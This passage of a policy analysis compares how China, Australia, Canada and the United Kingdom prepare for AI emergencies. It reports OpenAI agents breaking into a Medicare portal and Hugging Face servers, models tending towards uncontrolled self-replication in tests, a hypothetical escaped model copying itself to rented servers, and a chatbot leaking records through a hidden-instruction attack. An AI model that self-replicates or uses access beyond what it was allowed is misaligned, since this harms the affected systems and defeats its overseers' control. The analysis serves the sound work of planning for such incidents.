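China has already adopted much of what lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento are debating. Its national emergency plan gives officials broad duties and powers but hardly mentions AI. Its response guidelines for companies that run generative AI services, such as chatbots, deal mostly with leaks, hacking and forbidden content. Campaigners in Australia have urged their government to follow China's example.

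### What the national plan requires

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025 to replace one from 2005. It covers any sudden event that causes or could cause serious harm to society and needs an emergency response. These events include natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order such as terrorism.

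AI appears once in China's national emergency plan, in a list of subjects that local governments and ministries should monitor, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases, financial anomalies and network data security. The plan's term, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so translations vary. Officials must collect and share information, look for early signs of an emergency, and suggest warnings and countermeasures.

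Zhang and colleagues read the listing as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The list alone is weak evidence for that, because it also includes traffic conditions and population movements, which officials monitor on ordinary days. The plan's examples of accidents include cybersecurity and data incidents but not AI incidents. The listing does not require anyone to write an AI contingency plan, define a trigger or choose a lead agency for AI.

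An AI emergency would still fall under the plan, because the plan defines emergencies by their harm, not their cause. If AI agents attacked a power company, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, would probably coordinate the response, since the plan puts it in charge of cybersecurity emergencies. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, the National Health Commission would lead. Officials could act without first proving that AI was involved. The arrangement works less well for an event that is several kinds of emergency at once, although the central leadership can set up a national command for the most serious cases.

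Under the plan, the province where a major emergency happens directs the response by default. An AI model running in data centres across the country has no obvious home province, so a higher authority would take over or the provinces would respond jointly. This could delay the response if each province waited for another to raise the alarm.

Some of the plan's general rules suit AI emergencies well. An organisation where an emergency occurs must act at once to contain it and report truthfully to the local authorities. Officials must immediately report anything that might grow into a major emergency, whatever its current severity. For unlikely but extreme events, they should raise the response level decisively. The only deadline the plan gives in hours is that officials should normally hold a first press conference within 24 hours.

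The plan also lets officials close off areas, halt production and requisition property where the law allows. A Chinese official could therefore probably find a legal basis for disconnecting a data centre more easily than an American one. Agencies must rehearse their plans, and officials who fail to write plans or hold drills can face discipline. The American planning laws have no comparable penalty.

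Much of the detail belongs in specialised plans, which set the conditions for each level of response. For example, the industry ministry's plan for data security incidents defines an incident, sets four levels of severity and names the ministry group in charge. It is unclear whether any ministry has written an equivalent for AI.

### Xi Jinping's call for an emergency system

Three days after the national plan appeared, the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on public safety. President Xi Jinping discussed AI there alongside disaster prevention, food and drug safety and cybersecurity, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI.

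At another session in April, Xi called on China to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. This was a much more direct call for AI emergency planning than including AI on a monitoring list. The State Council then published a national security white paper that promised a "rapid, effective response" to risks from emerging technologies, including AI.

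Xi's remarks set a direction but did not settle which agency would build the system. Work on the response guidelines had already begun, and a draft had been public since December 2024. His remarks may have made the guidelines easier to finish.

### The guidelines for generative AI services

The guidelines come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a body under the CAC that writes many of China's technical AI standards. The committee gave the public two weeks to comment on the draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024). TC260 adopted the final version on 15 September 2025 and released it a week later.

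In the preface to a January 2026 draft in the same series, TC260's secretariat describes its practice guides as technical documents that offer guidance on standards. They are not laws, but the emergency guidelines help companies carry out the binding Interim Measures of 2023, which require many public AI services to register with regulators and pass a security assessment. A company that ignored the guidelines might find it harder to convince regulators that it was complying with the Measures.

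The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The categories follow an existing national standard for cybersecurity incidents, as LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains. Published summaries concentrate on three of them:

- Content incidents, in which a service produces harmful or illegal material. This includes explaining how to hack or steal data.
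- Data incidents, such as leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data.
- Cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or flooding a service with traffic until it fails.

The guidelines set four severity levels, based on the importance of the service and data affected, the business loss, and the harm to society. The levels are "especially major" (Level 1), "major" (Level 2), "significant" (Level 3) and "general" (Level 4). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* gives AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security as a possible Level 1 incident, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as a possible Level 2 incident. Summaries of the guidelines give no numerical thresholds for the levels, such as a number of victims or a sum of money.

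Providers should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately and Level 4 incidents through routine channels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). The summary does not define "immediately" in hours, but immediate reporting is still stricter than California's SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents.

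Most of the work falls to the companies, although the guidelines also apply to the government departments that respond to incidents:

| Phase | What a provider should do |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | Write response strategies and escalation procedures, form a response team, train staff and hold drills |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watch the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the system's traffic, and set automatic alerts |
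| Response | Assess the incident, activate the plan, report, investigate, suspend the service or retrain the model if necessary, and test the service before resuming |
| Review and improvement | Audit the response, share lessons, and update manuals and training |

These phases resemble those of China's Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, but the last one is narrower. The law's final phase is recovery and reconstruction, which under the national plan includes compensation, psychological support and rebuilding. Updating a company's manual does not help the people an incident harmed, so the recovery work would still fall to the government.

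### Classifying an incident

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that books appointments for hospitals in several provinces. An automatic alert shows that the chatbot is answering strangers' questions with patients' records. Engineers find that an attacker has used a hidden instruction to extract the records of two million people.

This is a data incident, although the method of attack might also justify calling it a cyberattack. Hospital bookings and medical records are important, and the harm to society is large. The business loss is smaller because patients can still book by telephone. The incident would probably be Level 2, because it closely matches the guidelines' example of a mass leak of personal data.

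The company's response team would report to the regulator immediately, suspend the chatbot, fix the vulnerability, and test the service before reopening it. Afterwards it would add the attack to its tests. The guidelines work well here because the company still controls the chatbot and the harm is a familiar kind that officials know how to rate.

### How the guidelines would work in a loss of control

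The earlier example of a model that copies itself to rented servers is much harder to classify. In the first hour, nobody has lost money or suffered harm, and if the model is unreleased, no public service is affected. An engineer who applied the three criteria literally might choose Level 4 and send a routine report, although the company would have only hours to stop the copies from spreading.

The national plan partly remedies this by requiring an immediate report of anything that may grow into a major emergency, whatever its level. But the engineer would have to recognise the danger and know that the general rule applies. TC260 could remove the doubt by stating that any confirmed copy outside a developer's control counts as Level 1, or at least Level 3.

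Another difficulty is that the guidelines are for providers of AI services, whereas the 2024 loss-of-control scenario and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face both began with models that a company was using or testing internally. The guidelines would give developers little reason to extend the recommended monitoring to those models, though a cautious one could do so and might catch signs such as unexplained traffic leaving a test environment.

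Containment also depends on the company still being able to stop the model, but Chinese developers have published the weights of some of their best models. In an article in *Science*, Chinese legal and industry experts, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, noted that China's rules exempt scientific research and the open release of models. They suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse. A loss of control might also begin during the exempted research.

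Concordia AI found that the emergency guidelines did not refer to loss of control and mentioned AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly. In the same month, however, TC260 added "prevent loss of control" as a principle to its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document on AI risks. Concordia AI also found that the guidelines closely parallel China's existing standards for managing cybersecurity incidents. Trivium China's analysts read them as a standard for controlling content, as the title of *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) shows.

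Concordia AI still expects the procedures to build capacity that could later be used for catastrophic risks. This seems right for their general parts. A company that has practised suspending a service at night and knows which regulator to call would lose less time in any emergency. But its staff would also need to know how to find copies of the model, which cloud providers to contact and when to stop trusting the model's own logs, and they would not learn these things from a drill about leaked medical records.

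China has had one small test of its response to a real AI agent. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on a user's computer, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that misbehaved. Zhang and colleagues point out that this was far short of a catastrophic loss of control. It was also easier for regulators to restrict users, many of whom they could command directly, than it would be to stop a system already spreading on its own.

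### The proposal for commitments in advance

Zhang and colleagues conclude that China has rules for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, but that its preparedness for catastrophic risk is "underdeveloped". They propose that Chinese regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to maintain frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if its model reaches a specific level of dangerous capability.

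For example, a developer might promise that if a model copied itself to a new server without help in more than one in ten tests, the company would move it to isolated machines, tell the CAC and postpone its release. The argument would then be about a test result instead of the likelihood of a catastrophe. That result could also serve as a trigger, which the TC260 guidelines lack for this kind of danger.

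The proposal can build on a framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, published in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" call for extra safeguards, and its "red lines" can stop further development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. China also has some experience testing models. In 2025 a government-affiliated institute tested 15 code-writing models from Chinese developers and rated two as high risk, partly because of how often non-experts could use such models to produce complete attack code. According to Concordia AI, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory found that more than half of 21 models tended towards uncontrolled self-replication in scenarios designed to encourage it.

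Voluntary commitments have a mixed record, which is the main reason to make them compulsory. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test models before release and during use, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. But none of the three Chinese companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks had published one, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories. Only three of 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey had published results of their risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues add that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A legal requirement would at least stop a company from abandoning such a promise when a competitor pulled ahead.

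A mandate would not solve the problems with testing for loss of control that RAND's researchers described. Regulators would also have to check the companies' results, or developers could choose easy tests. The policies mostly help with the first two phases, preparedness and monitoring. A developer could still lose control of a model whose dangerous ability no test had found, even if it followed its policy perfectly.

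For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud companies cut off the hardware a spreading model needs, and that companies call on pre-vetted outside experts. These ideas address the gap in the guidelines more directly than the safety policies do, because they do not require the developer to still control the model. The paper discusses them in only a few sentences.

They also recommend "blameless" reviews after an incident, in which investigators look for failures without punishing anyone, so that staff speak honestly. This would be hard to reconcile with the national plan, which uses the findings of official investigations to assign responsibility. Engineers who expected punishment would have a reason to report late, even though the plan forbids delays. Regulators could protect staff who report promptly and in good faith while still punishing concealment.

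### Changes in 2026

TC260 does not appear to have revised the emergency guidelines in 2026, but it has worked on related documents. In January it published a draft guide on the safe use of AI. In May its AI safety group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). In September it released version 3.0 of its governance framework, and China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and AI's biological risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

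An earlier TC260 plan listed future standards on loss of control and agent safety. Those standards would be a natural place to cover what the emergency guidelines omit. Until they exist, a company preparing for an escaped model has to combine the national plan's general duties with procedures TC260 wrote for other kinds of incidents.

### The incident channel with the United States

An escaped model could cross a border before either government understood what it was, so China would need more than a domestic plan. The World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the CAC, has proposed international emergency protocols for such a case, though it cannot commit any government to them. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the protocols would allow governments that identified a catastrophic risk to suspend dangerous experiments and halt a model's deployment.

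During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which would end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* was less positive, listing AI among the important issues that got only "a light touch".

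After the presidents met again in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to Reuters. The two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November, but it is unclear whether they did.

Before the May summit, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that the United States should keep any dialogue narrow while maintaining maximum pressure through export controls. An incident channel fits that advice fairly well because neither side has to give up anything to use it, but each has to believe the other's warnings. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese servers, officials in Beijing might suspect that a call from Washington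 was meant to disguise an attack. Washington would need to offer evidence they could check quickly, such as the addresses of the machines involved and samples of the agents' logs.

The channel also needs someone at each end who can act. In China, the CAC would probably coordinate the response to a cyber emergency, so routing calls through the foreign ministry would add a step. In the United States, no law or plan had specified who should take the call.

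## Crisis-plan proposals in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom

Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom would often be the ones making such a call, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American. The three governments can write plans, choose a lead agency and hold exercises, as the American proposals recommend, but in many emergencies the company that controlled the AI system would be outside their jurisdiction.

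### What a government can do about a model run abroad

A government in this position can block access to a model, protect its own infrastructure, cut off any computers within its borders that the model is using, or ask the developer's home government to step in. Which of these works depends on where the danger comes from.

If people inside the country were using a foreign chatbot to plan attacks, officials could tell internet providers to block it or order the developer's local office to withdraw it. A block would stop most users. If the danger came from an agent running abroad, blocking the developer's service would do very little. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that held statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. The model was internal, so there was no public service to block. Australian officials could only secure the portal and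 ask OpenAI what had happened.

| Response | What the government can do alone | What it needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Block access | Order internet providers or a local subsidiary to stop a service | A shutdown for users everywhere |
| Protect infrastructure | Disconnect systems, repair them or run them by hand | The developer's logs, showing what the agent did and how |
| Cut off computing power | Order domestic data centres to disconnect machines | The same order for servers in other countries |
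| Press the home government | Ask, complain publicly or join with other states | An official there with the power and the will to act |

The last of these is weak as long as no American official has clear power to order a shutdown. Even under the AI Kill Switch Act, the US Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, and might be slow to act on a foreign government's evidence of harm abroad.

These countries also have to plan for losing access to AI models they depend on. During the US export controls of June 2026, a Toronto hospital that relied on one of Anthropic's restricted models would have needed a backup, even though nothing had gone wrong in Canada.

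### The argument for an Australian plan

The fullest proposal from the three countries is *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on large-scale risks. They wrote it in response to the National AI Plan, which the Australian government released in December 2025. Open Forum republished the article from The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's publication.

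The *Keep Australians safe* section of the Australian government's AI plan, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the government is preparing for "any potential AI-related incident". It leaves major incidents to "existing processes and frameworks", chiefly the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework. The government promised only to consider how the framework handles AI harms, so that agencies would be clear about their roles.

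Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C)'s *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)*, a crisis may be "natural, human-induced or technology-caused", so an AI emergency would qualify. But the framework gives each listed hazard its own minister, coordinating department and national plan, and AI is not a listed hazard. Grundy and Sadler expect officials to fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents. Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan*, the Minister for Cyber Security would then lead.

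They object that the framework treats a cyber incident as damage to the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. They argue that an AI system that coaches someone through making a biological weapon does no such damage. They say the same of a model that escapes its operator and copies itself, because the harm comes from the model's behaviour and not from a compromised system. The first example is convincing, but the second is less so, since a model that copies itself to another company's servers without permission has compromised those servers. The cyber plan would usefully bring in people who understand the victim's network, but it might not bring in anyone who understands the model.

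Grundy and Sadler want Australia's crisis management framework to include AI as an explicit category with its own crisis plan. The plan would support the National Coordination Mechanism, through which the government convenes the organisations it needs in a crisis. In an AI crisis, these would include AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts, most of whom have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers. Officials would get to know them beforehand through the government's existing networks with critical infrastructure owners.

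The response options Grundy and Sadler list include restricting access to a model, changing its settings, rolling back a service, isolating affected systems and coordinating with the companies that supply computing power. Australia could isolate its own systems without help, but it would need the developer to change the settings of a model hosted in the United States. To strengthen the domestic options, they want the government to review the Security of Critical Infrastructure framework so that it clearly covers large suppliers of AI computing. They also want it to set up practical lines of communication with other countries, especially the United States, and add AI scenarios to the national emergency exercise programme.

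Most of this would be easy to do. PM&C's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024) records that officials added an annex on cyber incidents in September 2023, and they could presumably add one on AI in the same way. The review of critical infrastructure might lead to new legal duties for companies, which would take longer to introduce and be more contentious.

### Who would lead in Australia

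Grundy and Sadler's article does not name a lead agency, and several government bodies could take the role. The Department of Home Affairs is the "national security policy lead on AI" and already coordinates the response to cyber incidents. The AI Safety Institute monitors and tests models, but its role is to advise ministers and regulators. The Office of AI, created in July 2026, oversees the design of national AI standards. Otherwise, the National AI Plan leaves each agency responsible for AI harms in its own field.

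Sadler had raised the problem of leadership before. In August 2025, EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) announced a study, with Sadler as lead author, in which 64 experts assessed Australian law against five AI threats. Most found the law inadequate for all five. Sadler said existing regulators were well placed to deal with AI in medicine or aviation, but "no one is in charge" of the broader risks from general-purpose models. The press release comes from people campaigning for new law, so it may report the experts' views selectively. But the Medicare breach gave some support to the complaint about leadership, because the Prime Minister's department had to lead the review itself, with help from the national cyber coordinator, the signals intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and the agency that runs Medicare.

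The Australian government's existing policy on its own use of AI would not have classed the event involving OpenAI's agent as an AI incident. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, an event counts only if an Australian agency ran the system or directed its use.

### What the Medicare breach changed

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the Australian government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate and arranged to move the portal's data to a better-protected site. Ministers called the impact minor because the agent does not appear to have reached personal records.

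The breach was a hack, so the cyber arrangements fitted it fairly well, which weakens the argument that AI incidents need their own category. It is much better evidence for Grundy and Sadler's argument about building relationships in advance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, and that it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, shortly before the warning arrived, but good relations between leaders evidently did not give either side's security staff the right contact details.

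On 24 September, PM&C published *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of whether Australia's laws and arrangements could cope with a cyber incident involving AI. The review would cover reporting rules, escalation inside government, AI companies' duties and whether penalties are adequate, and would inform a wider look at crisis management.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report rogue behaviour immediately and open their models to evaluation. The recommendation itself, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber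 Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no rule or start date. Another recommendation is that officials explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, which could encourage companies to report before they are sure what happened.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also promised a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to put the new duties in a bill in 2027. National standards due by the end of 2026 are meant to establish how companies notify the government of an incident, but the deadline for notification was still unclear, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

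Parliament's AI inquiry questioned the companies in October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to it for the agents' access to government websites. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The hearing probably did not change the government's direction, because the review had been examining compulsory reporting since September. But it made the bill harder for the two companies to oppose later. They may still dispute the deadline, the definition of an incident or the size of the penalties.

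The breach therefore moved Australia towards regulation faster than towards a crisis plan. The government appears not to have announced a dedicated AI plan of the kind Grundy and Sadler want by early December. A regulator that receives prompt reports would be much better than a public inbox, but officials would still need to know who decides how to respond to a report that arrives overnight.

### Penalties, defences and diplomacy

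One recommendation is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh as saying that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. Australia could collect a fine from a company's local business, but prosecuting an executive who lives in California would usually require extradition from the United States. Either penalty, like California's lawsuit against OpenAI, would come too late to stop an incident.

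Protecting infrastructure depends much less on other countries. Playtech's *După incidentul OpenAI, sistemele informatice intră sub lupă*, relaying ABC News, reports that Home Affairs has told federal agencies to check their systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit. They must check the most important systems by the end of 2026 and the rest by the end of March 2027. The Medicare portal ran on the kind of old system these checks are meant to find.

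A department advisory from May 2026 had already warned that frontier AI was cutting the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack from days to hours. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the advisory told agencies to repair neglected basics, and that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected. This is sensible for a country that has to rent those models from abroad, because patching old software does not depend on a foreign supplier. But fixing the basics may not be enough. Hugging Face relied heavily on AI-based defences to contain OpenAI's agents, and an agency whose staff check their alerts once a day would struggle against an attack that takes hours.

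Albanese could voice his objections through diplomacy, but it gave him no control. He raised the breach with Altman, told the United Nations it was unacceptable, and joined more than 20 countries in backing a call from the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told the newspaper that companies wanting to operate in Australia should have to follow its rules and give regular updates on their evaluations. Making market access depend on these requirements would put pressure on companies, especially if a group of countries did the same. But Albanese was also trying to attract AI investment, which makes a threat to exclude those companies less credible.

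### Canada's white paper

The Canadian proposal covers a much larger upheaval. Tessari L'Allié (2025) wrote *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, a plan for federal leaders, on behalf of AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS), a non-profit he founded. By "AI crisis" he means a period of overlapping shocks: major accidents and attacks, conflict between states, mass unemployment, a collapse in tax revenue and public unrest. Only the accidents and attacks, and perhaps some of the conflicts, would count as AI emergencies. Lost income tax, for example, would be serious, but a finance ministry would have months of warning.

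The paper says AI that outperforms people could arrive in one to three years, based on leading companies' stated goals and recent technical trends. It concludes that governments may have "less than 18 months" to put global solutions in place, which would mean until about April 2027. AIGS Canada (2025) highlighted that figure when it released the paper. The AI Governance Tracker's *Preparing for the AI Crisis* page goes further than the paper, saying developers may build such systems within 18 months.

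Tessari L'Allié does not show how he arrived at 18 months. He concedes that the companies' forecasts could be wrong, and they are weak support because a company raising money has good reason to promise quick success. His better argument is that nobody will get a second chance to prepare, so a government should plan for the early end of the range. This argument justifies measures that would be worthwhile even if the forecast were ten years too early, but it is a weaker reason for reorganising the whole government around one date.

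He asked the government to take four actions by the third quarter of 2026:

1. Set up a permanent task force on human-level AI, chaired by the Prime Minister, with key ministers, opposition leaders and provincial premiers.
2. Start global talks and host a summit by early 2026.
3. Make Canada more resilient by building domestic computing capacity, strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing public finances for lost tax revenue.
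4. Hold nationwide public consultations on whether and how to pursue such systems.

Including the premiers is also a good idea for emergencies, because the provinces run hospitals and much of the electricity supply. The task force could more easily outlast a change of government if opposition leaders already sat on it. But the paper contains no trigger, playbook or exercise and does not specify who would respond to an incident, so the task force would have to work these out after it met.

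The white paper says Canada "cannot protect our citizens from its risks on our own", so domestic measures can only reduce secondary effects such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or the loss of foreign computing power. Even some of these measures need American help. Much of Canada's electricity grid connects with grids in the United States, so a Canadian utility that disconnected a compromised control system might have to coordinate with operators across the border.

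The paper mentions that governments could buy shares and board seats in foreign AI companies, a strategy that would suit a country with few leading developers. A board member might learn of a dangerous test result long before a foreign regulator did, but directors generally owe the company a duty of confidentiality, and one vote would not stop a project. A stake large enough to control a leading developer would cost far more than any of the other measures.

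Tessari L'Allié's main hope is that Canada could act as a neutral broker because it is unlikely to build such a system first, but for the same reason it has little to bargain with. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold direct talks, and the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the September appeal that Australia joined. Canada therefore looks less indispensable than the paper suggests, though these events do not show that a Canadian initiative would have failed.

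### Ottawa's response

The Canadian government does not appear to have replied publicly to the white paper. The closest it has come is its national AI strategy, *AI for All*, released in June 2026. The *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from the federal industry department (ISED), puts protecting Canadians first among six areas and promises more infrastructure under Canadian control. In the full strategy, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, writes about building resilience through new alliances so that Canadians have a choice of AI tools.

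This overlaps with the white paper's third action, but the government's reasons are mostly economic. According to The Next Web's *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy as Carney takes cues from Pope Leo*, the strategy includes a Canadian supercomputer by 2031, about four years after the white paper's window closes. Critics said the strategy lacked concrete timelines for safety. A domestic supercomputer would help if Washington restricted access to American models again, but it would not help stop an agent already attacking Canadian systems from abroad.

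AIGS has seen some of its earlier requests met. AI Governance Tracker's *Governing AI* records that AIGS's 2023 paper asked for an expert team in the Privy Council Office, which serves the Prime Minister, to coordinate federal action on AI, and that the 2024 edition asked for a Ministry of AI. Canada appointed its first AI minister in 2025, but other people had wanted one too, so the paper may not have been the cause. An AI minister could naturally lead the preparation of a plan, but commanding the response to an attack on hospitals or power stations would still involve the departments and provinces responsible for them.

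### Britain's emergency law

The United Kingdom's emergency powers are already broader than those an AI bill would need to create for a domestic crisis. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the need is urgent, and existing law may be too slow or too weak. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of money, energy, communications and health services. An AI-driven attack that closed hospitals could therefore qualify because of its effects, as it would under China's plan.

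Emergency regulations can requisition property and prohibit specified activities, so ministers could probably use them to disconnect a British data centre. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they relied on other laws, so officials would have little experience with them. The regulations also apply only within the United Kingdom, so ministers could not use them to disconnect servers abroad.

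The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious national risks, leaves a planning gap similar to Australia's. Its 2023 edition treated AI mainly as a long-term pressure on other risks, but included worst-case scenarios for cyberattacks on infrastructure. Departments therefore had a scenario to plan against for an attack on the power grid, but none for a model that had escaped from its developer. Britain's system of lead departments works best when the government has decided which department is responsible for a risk.

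Work published since then has only partly filled the gap. Aldane reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that the Government Office for Science released five scenarios for AI's future in July 2026 so that officials could test their policies against them. The scenarios are useful for long-term policy, but they are not a tabletop exercise. The incident-response work that the Cabinet Office announced in October could produce an operational plan.

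The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September 2026. It is unclear whether the government's October plans for legislation would amount to one. A bill could require companies with British customers to report incidents and cooperate with investigators, which the emergency law does not require outside an emergency. In December, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, addressed to Andy Burnham's government. It had also devoted a podcast, *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, to what a prime minister can do before the next AI shock.

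Britain has two advantages over Australia and Canada. Because DeepMind is in London, ministers could at least summon some of the people who build frontier models, although the company's American parent might have the final say over a shutdown. Britain also has the AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models and found several ways round the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. The institute's staff know engineers at the companies and could ask them for logs or technical advice within hours. A foreign developer could still refuse, and the government would then need help from Washington.

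## What the plans share and where their designs differ

Most of the eight cases call for companies to warn officials sooner and for governments to decide, before a warning arrives, who will respond. They differ on which body should act, what should prompt it to act, and whether it should be able to give companies orders. In the table, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom are one case with a row each.

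| Case and author | Lead body | Trigger | Binding power | Exercises | Prepared options | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US preparedness unit: Wasil and colleagues | New federal unit | Left to later plans | None specified | Regular drills | Scenario plans, flowcharts, contact lists | Does not exist |
| Loss-of-control plan and exercise: RAND | None; developers do the containing | None | None | Four sessions in 2025 | Developers' containment measures | Research only |
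| AI Action Plan: White House | None | None | None over developers | Only in later think-tank additions | Revised playbooks, response kits | Official policy, partly complete |
| Planning laws and bills: members of Congress | Homeland Security and FEMA, or the Pentagon | None | None in the two laws | One required after Homeland Security writes its annex | Annex on civilians' basic needs | Two laws in force; other measures dead or pending |
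| Shutdown bills: members of Congress | Homeland Security or Commerce | Incident, or imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency orders | Not a main provision | Developers' ability to shut systems down | In committee or under revision |
| California: legislature and governor | Cal OES for reports; none named for orders | Incident for reports; imminent threat for proposed orders | Reporting duty now; shutdown orders proposed | Regular shutdown tests proposed | Containment protocols with cloud providers proposed | Reporting law in force; shutdown power needs a new law |
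| China: party leadership, State Council and TC260 | Depends on the type of emergency | Severity of the incident | Broad powers in the national plan; guidelines not binding | Compulsory for agencies, advisory for companies | Escalation procedures, suspension and retesting of services | Plan and guidelines both in effect |
| Australia: Grundy and Sadler | None named | Unspecified | Existing law, which they want reviewed | AI scenarios in the national programme | Access limits, rollback, isolation of systems | No dedicated AI plan; reporting bill due in 2027 |
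| Canada: AIGS Canada | Task force under the Prime Minister | Unspecified | None | None | None for a sudden emergency | No public reply from the government |
| United Kingdom: government | One department for each risk | Ministers' judgement of serious damage | Temporary emergency regulations | Unspecified for AI | Incident-response work under way | Emergency law in force; AI measures announced in October |

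### Law, official policy and proposals

Legislators have required officials to plan and, in California and New York, companies to report, but they have been much slower to let anyone stop an AI system. The 2022 act on catastrophic risks and the Pentagon's steering committee are federal law, and New York's reporting rules take effect in January. The AI Action Plan and China's national plan are official policy. China's response guidelines and the October practices for AI agents are advice, and the White House accord is voluntary. The powers written specifically for shutting down a dangerous AI system, in the two House bills and California's recommendations, are still proposals.

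Congress may take some time to change this. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. Lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should displace state ones, or whether the Senate needed a new committee on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, said that week that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest in kill switches from both parties but forecasts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. States may move faster. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills in state legislatures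 as of July, though few concern emergencies.

### A new office or an added duty

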